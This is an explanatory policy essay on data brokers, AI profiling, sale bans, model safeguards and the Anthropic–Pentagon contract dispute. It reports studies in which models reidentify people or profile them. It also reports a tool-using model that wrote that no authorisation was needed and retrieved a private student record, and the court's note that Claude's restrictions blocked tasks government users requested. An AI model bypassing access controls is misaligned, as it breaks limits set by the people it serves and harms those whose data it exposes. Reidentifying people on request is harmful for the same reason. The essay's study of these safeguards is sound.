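# Does regulating data brokers limit the harms of AI profiling?

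## Data brokers, AI profiling, and what it would mean for a rule to work

A data broker is a business that collects and sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship, most of whom have never heard of it. Its customers are companies, government agencies and sometimes private individuals who want to find a person, confirm an identity, target an advertisement, or infer someone's income, health, beliefs or movements. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to make such inferences. Companies have profiled people by computer for decades. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make profiling cheaper and can use material that older software could not read.

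Governments can limit profiling with supply-side rules, which govern the collection, sale or deletion of personal data. California's Delete Act of 2023, for example, requires data brokers to register with the state and delete a person's data on request. AI developers can adopt model-level safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring, terms of use and contracts that keep customers from using a model to profile people. Legislatures can also write use-based rules, which restrict what anyone may do with personal data or a profile, whatever its source. How much each approach can limit profiling depends a good deal on how the data trade works.

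### Where the data comes from and who buys it

California's public register of data brokers lists about 570 firms, including advertising companies, sellers of location data and people-search sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). It also includes General Motors and the phone carrier T-Mobile, as Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026) noted. Both companies have customers of their own, but state definitions of a broker differ, and California's covers any firm that sells data about a person that it collected outside a deliberate interaction with that person, as Francis (2026) explains in *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage*.

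Much of brokers' data comes from public records. *Understanding Data Brokers* (2026), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, lists records such as county property records, voter files, hunting licences and changes of postal address. Brokers also collect data through surveys, warranty cards and contest entries.

Shops also supply data to brokers. A supermarket's record of what its loyalty-card holders buy is first-party data, which is data that a company collects from its own customers or users. Once the supermarket sells a copy, the buyer holds data on people it has never dealt with. The American grocer Kroger ties more than 95 per cent of its transactions to a loyalty card. When one Oregon shopper asked for his file under the state's privacy law, Kroger acknowledged that it might have sent his data to more than 50 companies,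 including one of the country's largest data brokers. Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles* describes the file, which was 62 pages long and had the wrong sex, income, education and household size for him.

Cars are a newer source. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that General Motors had collected precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles and sold it without drivers' consent. A final FTC order bars the company for five years from passing such data to consumer reporting agencies, the firms that compile credit reports and similar files.

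Phones yield some of the most detailed data, and much of it leaks out through advertising. A phone's operating system assigns it an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies track its activity and target ads to it. When an app has ad space to fill, software in the app sends details from the phone to an ad exchange in a "bid request". The request includes the identifier and, if the user has location sharing on, the phone's precise location. The exchange passes the request to potentially dozens of advertisers, who bid for the space, and the winner's ad appears within a fraction of a second. The losing bidders also receive the data, and FTC staff, citing outside experts, write that few if any technical controls stop them from keeping it.

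The FTC's *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, a complaint against a broker in Georgia, gives an idea of the scale. Mobilewalla bid in these auctions and kept the data even when it lost, which violated the exchanges' terms. By the company's estimate, about 60 per cent of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from auctions, and in 2019 alone it gathered locations for more than 273 million advertising identifiers. It bought the rest of its data from other brokers and aggregators, including phone numbers already matched to identifiers. Some of those suppliers drew on thousands of apps, but Mobilewalla typically checked the privacy notices of only three to five.

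Data brokers sell records and also inferences, which are facts about a person worked out from other data. These include whether someone will buy a product, take up a hobby or need a particular service, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026). When consumers asked one major broker for their files, they found entries on their weight, their drinking and their likelihood of having a mammogram. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) lists Disney, General Motors, insurers and banks among the buyers.

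Brokers also sell to police forces, federal agencies, state governments and AI companies. In California's 2026 register, 32 brokers reported selling to developers of generative AI. The register depends on what brokers choose to report, and some report inaccurately. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, counted 33 brokers that reported sales or transfers to entities in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Seven of them then told EPIC that their entries were wrong (*The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California*, 2026).

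Some of the trade is useful. Banks use broker data to check identities and catch fraud, and public health researchers use it too. CIPL's *Data Brokers and Proportionate Regulation* (2026) contrasts firms that stop fraud or widen access to credit with firms that enable stalking or target old people with predatory offers. A rule on the sale of data can restrict all of these firms unless its drafters write exceptions, and each exception leaves some data on the market.

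### One person's records

A hypothetical case shows where each kind of limit would apply. Ruth Hallam, a bookkeeper in Sacramento, is three months pregnant, has told only her family, and is looking for a new job.

Ruth opens a free weather app with location sharing on. The app auctions an advertising slot, and a broker bids and loses but keeps the request, which contains her advertising identifier, her coordinates and the time. After a few months the broker has thousands of these records. A supply-side rule could act when the data is collected, before the broker has a file on her. The FTC's order against Mobilewalla does this for one company by forbidding it to collect or keep auction data for any purpose except taking part in the auction.

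Ruth also uses a supermarket loyalty card when she buys folic acid tablets, antacids and a book of baby names. The supermarket sells its purchase records to the same broker, with each customer's email address "hashed", or turned into a string of letters and numbers. The same address always gives the same string, so two companies can match their records without exchanging the address itself. The broker has already bought a list that pairs hashed emails with advertising identifiers, and uses it to link Ruth's purchases to her movements.

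Several supply-side rules could act at this stage. Ruth could tell the supermarket not to sell her data, if she knew it was selling it. A sale ban, which forbids selling a category of data whether or not anyone asks, would stop the broker from selling her location to anyone. Or she could use California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one person's request to every registered broker. Brokers had to begin processing those requests on 1 August 2026, according to the *California Data Broker Registry* from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. Her request would cover the broker's copy of her data and the inferences drawn from it, but the supermarket would keep its own copy.

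Next the broker sells the file to a company that screens job applicants. An employee there gives it to a language model and asks it to describe the applicant's household, health and plans. The file shows that Ruth's phone is at one address at night and at an accountant's office during working hours, and that it was at a maternity clinic on two Tuesday mornings. The model combines this with her purchases and writes that she is probably pregnant and likely to take leave within the year. Model-level safeguards would act at this point. The model might refuse, or the developer might notice an account submitting thousands of such files and close it. Neither can happen if the screening company runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines.

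The employer then reads the description and interviews somebody else. A use-based rule applies to this decision. The main American example is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which since 1970 has governed reports on a person's credit, character or way of life that help decide eligibility for credit, insurance or employment. Francis classes it as use-based because it covers brokers only when their data goes into such reports. It would not normally cover a nappy maker that used Ruth's profile to choose which advertisement to show her.

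### What AI adds to older record matching

Brokers joined records through shared identifiers long before language models existed, and Mobilewalla drew inferences without such models, using a rule that someone had to devise and write. It put virtual boundaries around maternity clinics, found the phones that had been inside, and sold the result as an audience of expectant mothers.

A language model can infer traits from purchases without the rule. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes a system at a major Japanese bank that looks for sets of purchases recurring across customers and asks a model what each set suggests about the buyers. Baby formula, nappies and a cot bought within the same period point to a recent birth far more strongly than any one of them alone. For each set, the model writes short descriptions, such as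 "education-focused parent of a school-age child", and scores each from 0 to 1 for how commonly it holds among such buyers. The model is not limited to a fixed list of categories. The score matters because a fluent description can be as wrong as Kroger's file on the Oregon shopper, and someone reading the finished profile may never see how weak the guess was.

AI can also link anonymous accounts to people by reading unstructured text. Earlier methods needed either data in matching columns or hours of work by a skilled investigator. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) avoided both requirements by having models read ordinary posts and comments. They note that the models use the same clues a good investigator would, but the models cost less.

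Low cost lets a few people process a great many records. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave AI agents simulated phone location traces modelled on real broker data. The agents correctly identified 18 of 43 people, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per attempt. Mitsuhashi and colleagues estimate that calling a model once for each of tens of millions of bank customers would cost between $10,000 and $100,000. Their method has the model examine patterns instead of customers, which cuts the number of cases almost a thousandfold.

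That bank uses its own customers' transactions. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built profiles for under $3 each from a name, an affiliation and the public web. Neither system needs a broker, so a rule on brokers would not affect either.

### The harms at issue

A profile can raise the price a person pays or lead a company to refuse them service. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) describes how two brokers turned General Motors' driving data into risk scores for car insurers, after which drivers faced higher premiums or had their applications refused. Inaccurate files can cause similar harm, and EPIC's *Data Brokers* lists credit, housing and jobs among the things people wrongly lose because of them.

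Profiling can also be used to discriminate, even by traits that nobody recorded. Mobilewalla estimated the race of people at the 2020 protests over George Floyd's death partly from phone location data showing which places of worship they had visited. It also helped clients target pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers.

Stalkers and fraudsters buy data too. In 2021 a group of Colorado Catholics used app location data it had bought to expose a priest whose phone had been at gay venues. The US Justice Department charged the broker Epsilon with knowingly selling data on millions of elderly Americans, some with dementia, to scammers over a decade.

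Government surveillance is the remaining worry, because an agency can buy a record of someone's movements instead of seeking a warrant. Mobilewalla transferred precise location data for government purposes, and it could search its archive for phones that had been at a past rally.

### A rough formula for effectiveness

Nobody can observe directly how much profiling a broker law prevents, because buyers do not publish the profiles they make. It is still possible to say what the answer depends on. For a supply-side rule:

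*reduction in profiling ≈ reliance on bought data × share of that data the rule covers × share of brokers that obey × (1 − share replaced from elsewhere)*

Reliance on bought data is the share of harmful profiling that uses any data from brokers. The last factor accounts for substitution, where buyers replace restricted data with data from another seller, source or method.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of harmful profiling relies on bought data, the rule covers half of that data, half of the brokers obey, and buyers replace 40 per cent of what they lose. The rule then cuts harmful profiling by only 9 per cent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09), though none of the four numbers looks very bad alone. If every broker obeyed, the reduction would double to 18 per cent. If the rule also covered all bought data and buyers could replace none of it, the reduction would reach its maximum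 of 60 per cent, because the other 40 per cent of harmful profiling does not rely on bought data.

The formula is a way to organise evidence, not a forecast. Its factors may not be independent. If the half of brokers that comply are small firms holding only a fifth of the covered data, the third factor is 0.2 and the reduction falls to 3.6 per cent. Compliance can also increase substitution, because a buyer whose usual broker has deleted a file has a reason to go to a broker that has not.

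A rule can reduce profiling and harm by different amounts. Precise location may be a small part of what brokers sell, but it is especially useful to stalkers, so banning its sale could greatly reduce stalking with little effect on profiling in general. A rule's effect is best estimated separately for each harm.

For safeguards in AI models the parallel is:

*reduction in profiling ≈ share of profiling done on restricted models × how often the restriction holds × (1 − share moved to other models)*

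An advantage of controls on the model is that a refusal works equally well on bought records, scraped web pages and a company's own customer files. These controls are weaker when the developer cannot monitor how the model is used. Thees and colleagues ran their agents on a commercial model through its developer's servers, but they judge that open-weight models of moderate size could plausibly handle much of the work on ordinary hardware, where no developer keeps a log. The pipeline that Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe already runs on a model from the open-weight Qwen3 family on the operator's own premises. Nothing suggests that this pipeline harms anyone, but the model's developer could not detect harm through monitoring if it did.

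A use-based rule has to be measured differently, because it leaves the profile in existence and forbids decisions made with it. Its effect depends on the share of harmful decisions it forbids and the share of decision-makers who obey it. Substituting other data or models changes neither share. Detection does affect compliance, but violations are hard to detect. In the invented case, Ruth Hallam knows only that she did not get an interview.

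## The case for restricting the sale of personal data

Advocates of limits on the data trade want laws of varying strictness. The strictest is a sale ban, which five states now have for at least some sensitive data. New Jersey joined them in the summer of 2026 with a ban that covers every category its privacy law counts as sensitive and applies to any seller, no matter how few people's records it holds. EPIC calls such bans a "clear trend among states" in *New Jersey Bans the Sale of Sensitive Data, Creates Data Broker Registry* (2026). EPIC (2026) wrote in April 2026 that federal privacy laws "generally do not regulate the commercial aggregation of personal data". The federal statutes that do apply cover only certain sectors or types of information.

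More than 130 organisations, including Demand Progress, EPIC, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Wikimedia Foundation, want a narrower rule that would restrict the government's purchases of data. In March 2026 they wrote to the leaders of Congress about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They urged Congress not to renew it unless agencies must get a court's approval before buying data about people in the United States that they would otherwise need a court order to seize. In the letter, Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), they write that brokers' data forms a mosaic of each American's life that exposes "where we sleep, what we believe, whom we vote for". They were responding partly to a *New York Times* report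 that the Defense Department was requiring AI companies to support the analysis of bulk commercial data, including location and web browsing.

Stanford HAI's August 2026 brief recommends that other states copy California's register of brokers and add automated privacy requests, standard reporting and a right for individuals to sue. It also argues that privacy protections should extend to AI development, because brokers and developers of generative AI work in the same data ecosystem. Jennifer King, one of the researchers, says in Stanford's *Study finds only 9% of data brokers follow California's privacy law* that people need some control over "the entire coursing river of their data". According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, Californians have no general right to sue because legislators gave it up in 2018 in a deal that kept a stronger privacy measure off the ballot. The Stanford proposals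 would not ban sales, since brokers could still sell a person's data until that person objects.

### Why control the records

The argument for controlling the records starts with how cheap AI has made it to combine them. A set of coordinates, a bottle of folic acid and a scrambled email address would not embarrass Ruth Hallam on their own. The harm came from joining these records. If anyone who has the records can afford to combine them, a legislature that wants to prevent this has to limit who gets them.

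A rule on sales also applies whatever software the buyer uses. A broker that may not sell Ruth's location may not sell it to a firm using a commercial chatbot or to one running an open-weight model on its own computers. Enforcement is simpler too, at least in principle, because California has a register of brokers, while nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

Violations are easier to prove for the same reason. A sale leaves a contract, a payment and a file transfer, and a regulator can prove the violation by finding them. It would be much harder to show that Ruth lost her interview because of a profile. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI* quotes letters from another coalition, which warned that AI will make privacy violations "harder to detect, easier to scale".

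A sale rule can also prevent harm, which matters most when no remedy could repair it. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a broker that sold a week of data on visits to Planned Parenthood clinics for $160, enough for a buyer to identify individual visitors' phones. Stanford HAI cites a lawyer who in 2020 used information he found online to locate a federal judge, Esther Salas, and shot her son dead at their home. This case is weaker support for a sale rule because the information was publicly available, and a rule that exempts public records might not have kept it from him.

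Finally, restricting sales would leave thieves fewer files to steal, because companies would assemble fewer of them and each sale creates another copy of the data. Stanford HAI lists data breaches first among the risks that brokers create. However, a sale ban would remove only the copies, and thieves could still steal the data that Ruth's supermarket holds.

### Why opting out protects little

Many advocates distrust laws that require individuals to act first to protect their data. Consumer Reports urged California's governor to sign a ban on selling sensitive data, praising the bill's "default protections". Opting out takes effort, and companies can make it harder. According to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Meta Make it Hard for Users to Stop Data Sales* (2026), EPIC researchers examined 38 companies and found that several had no opt-out process and some charged a fee.

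Better design could fix much of this. Gueorguieva and colleagues write that few iPhone owners limited tracking by advertisers while Apple kept the option deep in the phone's settings, and that many more did so once Apple put the question on screen when an app first opened. California has DROP, and from January 2027 the state will also require browsers to support a signal that tells every website not to sell the user's data. The Stanford researchers expect even modest use of DROP to affect the market, given the size of California's population.

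A second weakness, which no design can fix, is that one person's data is also evidence about other people. Economists call such an effect on someone outside a transaction an externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which people sell their data to a platform and every sale reveals something about people whose traits are correlated with the seller's.

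In the model each person has a trait that the platform wants to know, and each person's record is a noisy measurement of that trait. The platform combines the records it has bought into a best estimate for everyone, including people who sold nothing. "Leaked information" about a person is the amount by which those records reduce the average squared error of the estimate. In the simplest case every pair of people has the same correlation, ρ, and the noise in a record varies as much as the trait does. The general formula then reduces to this, for a person who shares nothing while *k* neighbours share:

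*share of uncertainty removed = kρ² ÷ (2 + (k − 1)ρ)*

### Ten neighbours and an eleventh

As a made-up example, suppose a broker wants to know how much Ruth spends at the pharmacy each month. Household spending in her town typically differs from the average by $200, and a pharmacy record measures a household's usual spending with an error of about the same size. Neighbours resemble each other in age and income, so the correlation between any two neighbours' spending is 0.5.

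Ruth refuses to share her record, but her ten neighbours share theirs. With ρ = 0.5 and *k* = 10, the formula gives 2.5 ÷ 6.5, or 38 per cent. The broker's best estimate of how far Ruth's spending differs from the town average is the sum of her neighbours' differences, divided by 13. If the neighbours spend an average of $130 each above the town average, the sum is $1,300, and the broker guesses that Ruth spends $100 above it. The table gives the typical error of such a guess.

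| Whose pharmacy records the broker has | Typical error in its estimate for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | $200 |
| Five neighbours' | $166 |
| Nine neighbours' | $158 |
| Ten neighbours' | $157 |
| Ruth's only | $141 |
| Ruth's and ten neighbours' | $123 |

Ruth's refusal helps her by keeping the broker's error at $157 instead of $123, but she cannot get it back to $200 on her own. If one neighbour also refuses, the error rises by about a dollar, and if half of them refuse, it rises by nine. Modest use of a deletion platform would therefore protect its users far more than it would protect their neighbours. Only a rule that covered all eleven households would return the broker to the town average.

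The same effect lowers the price of data. In the model, a person will sell her record for an amount proportional to what it adds to the platform's knowledge. Ruth's record removes half the uncertainty about her if she is the first to sell, but less than a quarter if she sells after her ten neighbours, so she would then accept less than half the price. As the correlation approaches 1, the price approaches zero. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people who sell their data for almost nothing may still value their privacy highly, and that competition between platforms does not correct the price.

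They also show that closing a data market would raise total welfare when people who value their privacy more than the platform values their data lose more from the market than everyone else gains. In one example, ten people value their privacy slightly less than the platform values their data, and another ten value it more. If the correlation between members of the two groups is only 0.1, the condition implies that closing the market is better once the second group values its privacy at more than about 2.25 times the platform's valuation.

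This result is theoretical, and nobody has measured those valuations for the broker trade. The model also favours an open market in some cases, for instance when the data of the people who care most about privacy reveals nothing about others, and others' data reveals nothing about them. Acemoglu and colleagues would rather have a trusted intermediary remove the information about other people from each record. Their model supports collective limits on data sharing, and a sale ban is the bluntest of these.

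### Data about groups

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, makes a similar point about law with a hypothetical case. Adam, who regrets his time in a gang, posts photographs of his tattoo on a website and labels them as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website and uses the photographs to train a recognition tool, which the police use to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Giving Adam a stronger right to refuse would not help Ben, because Adam does not want to refuse. Ben has no right to exercise, since none of the data came from him.

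Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal, and argues that privacy law regulates almost only the vertical one. She accepts that data has externalities but thinks the comparison with pollution is misleading. Smoke is an unwanted by-product of a factory, but a data company collects Adam's photograph because of what it reveals about people like Ben. Such a company loses almost nothing when one person refuses to share data, although the whole collection is worth a great deal.

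Viljoen proposes democratic control over which data gets collected and for what purposes. A sale ban partly resembles this, since a legislature decides once for everybody. But she also wants institutions that would allow socially useful collection, and a ban on a whole category of data cannot do that by itself.

### When permitted data reveals banned facts

The most serious objection to sale bans is that the records still permitted for sale can reveal the facts a ban was meant to keep off the market. This objection comes mainly from scholars who want stronger privacy law. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that machine learning draws sensitive conclusions from data that looks irrelevant, so nobody can say in advance which data needs protection. A model can also learn a pattern from one set of people and apply it to others who were never in the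 data, so a law that protects "your" data misses what she calls "information that might be about you".

Paul Ohm recalls in a Jotwell review that the retailer Target could predict customers' pregnancies from changes in their shopping. A ban on selling medical records would not have covered the shopping data. In *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, Cofone (2026) argues that better enforcement of deletion rights against data brokers would not solve the problem, because the power to predict comes from patterns in many people's data and survives the deletion of any one person's records. Moran adds, in *Using the Current FISA Reauthorization Debate to Close the Data Broker Loophole*, that a ban on government purchases leaves private companies free to keep assembling the data.

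Advocates of bans can reply that inference from a substitute is usually less accurate than the record itself. Suppose a state bans the sale of pharmacy records but not grocery records, and that grocery records indicate pharmacy spending with an error of $400, twice the $200 error of pharmacy records. If the broker buys grocery records for Ruth and all ten neighbours, its typical error is $158, compared with $123 before the ban and $200 with no data. The ban has removed a little under half of the accuracy that the broker gained from pharmacy records. It would have removed less if grocery records were a better substitute, and all of that accuracy if it had covered them too.

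A ban on selling personal information achieves less when buyers can infer the same information from other data, as they often can with pregnancy and income. A phone's location at a particular time is much harder to infer from shopping records, which is a good reason to restrict the sale of precise location data first, as several states have done.

A ban might also stop companies from learning the link between groceries and pharmacy spending, because they need records of both to discover it. Models trained before the ban would still contain the link. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to require the deletion of unlawfully collected data and related AI models. But the argument for a ban is weaker for large language models, which learn what folic acid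 is for from ordinary text and don't need a broker's records to make the connection.

Cofone also argues that less accurate inferences are not always less harmful. A stalker with five possible addresses, one of them correct, can check them all quickly, and a false inference that someone has had an abortion can harm her as much as a true one. He proposes ongoing duties for institutions that draw inferences, including ways to review and challenge their conclusions and limits on how they use them. Solow-Niederman would have regulators look at the companies that process data, and even at mergers that increase their computing power, though she acknowledges that science also relies on inference.

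A legislature could write a sale ban to cover inferred facts, as DROP requests already do. The ban would still not apply to a company that buys permitted data, infers a covered fact from it and never sells that fact.

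## The case for safeguards in AI models, and how well they hold

A company that infers a pregnancy from permitted data and keeps the conclusion to itself still needs software to make the inference. If it uses a commercial language model, the model's developer can refuse the work, wherever the data came from. Developers already have several ways to refuse, which differ mainly in how much the developer can learn about what a customer is doing.

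### What a developer can detect

Suppose the company that screens job applicants uploads Ruth Hallam's file and asks a commercial model about her household, health and plans. The model may refuse because its developers trained it on examples of requests to decline and rewarded it for declining them. The clinic visits in the file might prompt a refusal, but the model has only the conversation to work from, so it can't tell whether Ruth agreed to the screening or how many other applicants' files the company has sent that day. Training also makes a refusal more likely but not certain, so the same request can fail once and succeed an hour later. A developer or business customer can reinforce the training with a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, such as one not to identify anonymous people.

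Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user, and block anything in a forbidden category. Developers can update them without retraining the model. But a filter usually judges one exchange at a time, so it may miss profiling in a request to describe a job applicant, which looks like ordinary office work.

Account monitoring uses much more information, including how many files the screening company has sent and how similar they are. But by the time the developer notices the pattern and closes the account, the company already has most of its profiles.

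Terms of use let a developer close a customer's account without proving that anyone broke a law. Large buyers often negotiate their own contracts, which can forbid a purpose, such as mass surveillance, that nobody could recognise from any single request. Compliance is hard to check, however. If the buyer is an intelligence agency working on a classified network, the developer may have little more than the agency's word.

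### Why limit the model

Only a few companies make the most capable models, and each can change its own rules without waiting for a legislature. A developer can rewrite its terms or add a filter in far less time than the nearly three years California gave data brokers to start processing deletion requests after it passed the Delete Act.

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) recounts the case from OpenAI's threat report. The account holders had used ChatGPT to debug a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations, and their promotional material described sending the results to Chinese authorities. They had also asked ChatGPT to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

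No rule on data brokers would have applied to this work, because the material was on social media and nobody needed to buy it. A safeguard in the model covers this kind of material as well as stolen databases.

OpenAI's report is weaker evidence of how much surveillance such bans prevent. The bans took away a programming assistant, but the people who wrote the tool could have kept working on it with other software. Developers also publish only the cases they find and choose to disclose, so outsiders cannot tell what share of surveillance work developers catch.

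The remaining argument for model-level safeguards is that they don't restrict the data trade. A ban on data sales can cut off a bank's fraud team along with everyone else. A developer could instead refuse to compile a dossier on Ruth and still help the bank spot a forged application, but only if its models can distinguish the two kinds of request.

### How often models refuse

Researchers have measured for years how often AI models refuse harmful requests, but Hussain knew of no earlier benchmark devoted to surveillance. Between March and May 2026, Hussain put 55 plainly worded requests to ChatGPT's public website without logging in, and a person reviewed every answer. The requests ranged from planning camera networks to profiling individuals and inferring their health. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them, or 60 per cent. It helped with six of the seven requests to plan physical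 surveillance systems and two of the seven requests to design automated surveillance workflows.

Those figures do not show how often ChatGPT helps real users with surveillance. Hussain wrote the requests to bring out a range of answers instead of sampling what people ask. Some of the requested tasks, such as placing cameras around a city, can be lawful. The website also did not show which version of the model was answering.

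Chen and colleagues tested something closer to a broker's product, asking commercial models to profile 30 consenting researchers from a name and an affiliation. Without web search, Qwen3 Coder refused 29 of the 30 requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 21 each, GPT-4o refused three and DeepSeek V3 refused none. Every model they tested with web search answered every request.

The models refused most often without search, when almost none of the facts they gave were correct. With search, about 71 per cent of GPT-4o's facts were correct, but only 3 per cent of DeepSeek V3's were, even when it complied.

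The exception was Google's Deep Research, a product for long web investigations, which refused all 30 requests when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model refused only one in 30 when it ran in the researchers' own profiling system. Much of the protection therefore seems to have come from the product, so a company that builds on the model may not get it. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and summarising an academic's career is among the most innocent kinds of profiling, so the results are better evidence of missing safeguards than of bad judgment in hard cases.

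Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tried harder cases with invented data. Each test gave a model two tables of ten records, one anonymous and one with customer identifiers, with exactly one person appearing in both. The researchers made 60 pairs of tables and used each pair with three different requests, for 180 cases. The user asked the model to run an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write many reviews also spend more, to find anyone who appeared in both tables, or to find one particular customer.

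The table gives the share of cases in which the model identified the right person, before and after the researchers added a standing instruction to protect privacy.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Anyone who appears in both tables | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| One particular customer | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |

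Claude 4.5 almost never refused an explicit request to identify somebody. GPT-5 refused selectively, including in a quarter of the cases that combined location data with a named target. The result in the top row is in some ways more worrying. When asked only to compare two tables, Claude 4.5 matched an anonymous record to a customer in about three-quarters of cases. A filter for harmful requests would not flag such a request.

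The right-hand figures are the best evidence in these studies that developers could do more. One instruction nearly stopped GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 from identifying people. But it also made Claude 4.5 refuse legitimate comparisons, so when the user asked about a particular customer, the model's score for completing the task fell from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82, which shows that such a large loss is not inevitable, though the same instruction may not keep lawful uses open in every model.

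A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still carry them out when it can use tools, such as a database search. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that five models all declined, in plain chat, to send a student's full academic history to a personal email address outside the normal access procedure. In another test, a model with access to a records tool wrote that no authorisation was necessary and retrieved a student's private record twice. A company that tested its model only in conversation would have missed this failure.

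### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also write a limit into a customer's contract, so it does not depend on the model recognising a prohibited use. In 2026 an important customer refused to accept such a limit from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

The military brought Claude into its classified systems through a pilot programme. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the contract prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but on 26 February it refused to give up the two prohibitions. Bot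 Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

The government did more than end a contract. Hegseth wrote on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology (Venable, *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude companies whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

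Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes to designate it a supply chain risk. Anthropic (2026) notes in its brief that a federal court in California suspended one of the two designations later that month. The judge, Rita Lin, ruled against the Pentagon again in August, and Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was likely to appeal. The other designation stayed in force after the ruling, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, said publicly that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

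The challenge to that other designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed an active military conflict against financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

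Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion upholding the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude to block work the department considered legitimate.

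The two courts also differed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The appeals court majority found that it had acted over a contract term it regarded as essential, not over the company's support for regulating AI.

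In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the D.C. Circuit to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

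### Whether a supplier should set the limit

The Pentagon maintains that the clause was unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes both him and Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

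Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, made this argument more fully in an AFPI statement. He said that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic is unelected, an officer whose software refuses a task mid-operation has no quick way to appeal, and another company with the same power might use it for worse reasons.

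Those are good arguments against a supplier's control over military operations, but they do less to explain the dispute over surveillance. If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, a clause forbidding it should not restrict the Pentagon any further, unless the two sides define the phrase differently, as they appear to. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count its bulk purchases of commercially available information as mass domestic surveillance. Amodei was concerned that agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anybody's life "automatically and at massive scale". An "any lawful use" term would permit that analysis. How far Anthropic's clause would have prevented it depends on which definition of surveillance applied.

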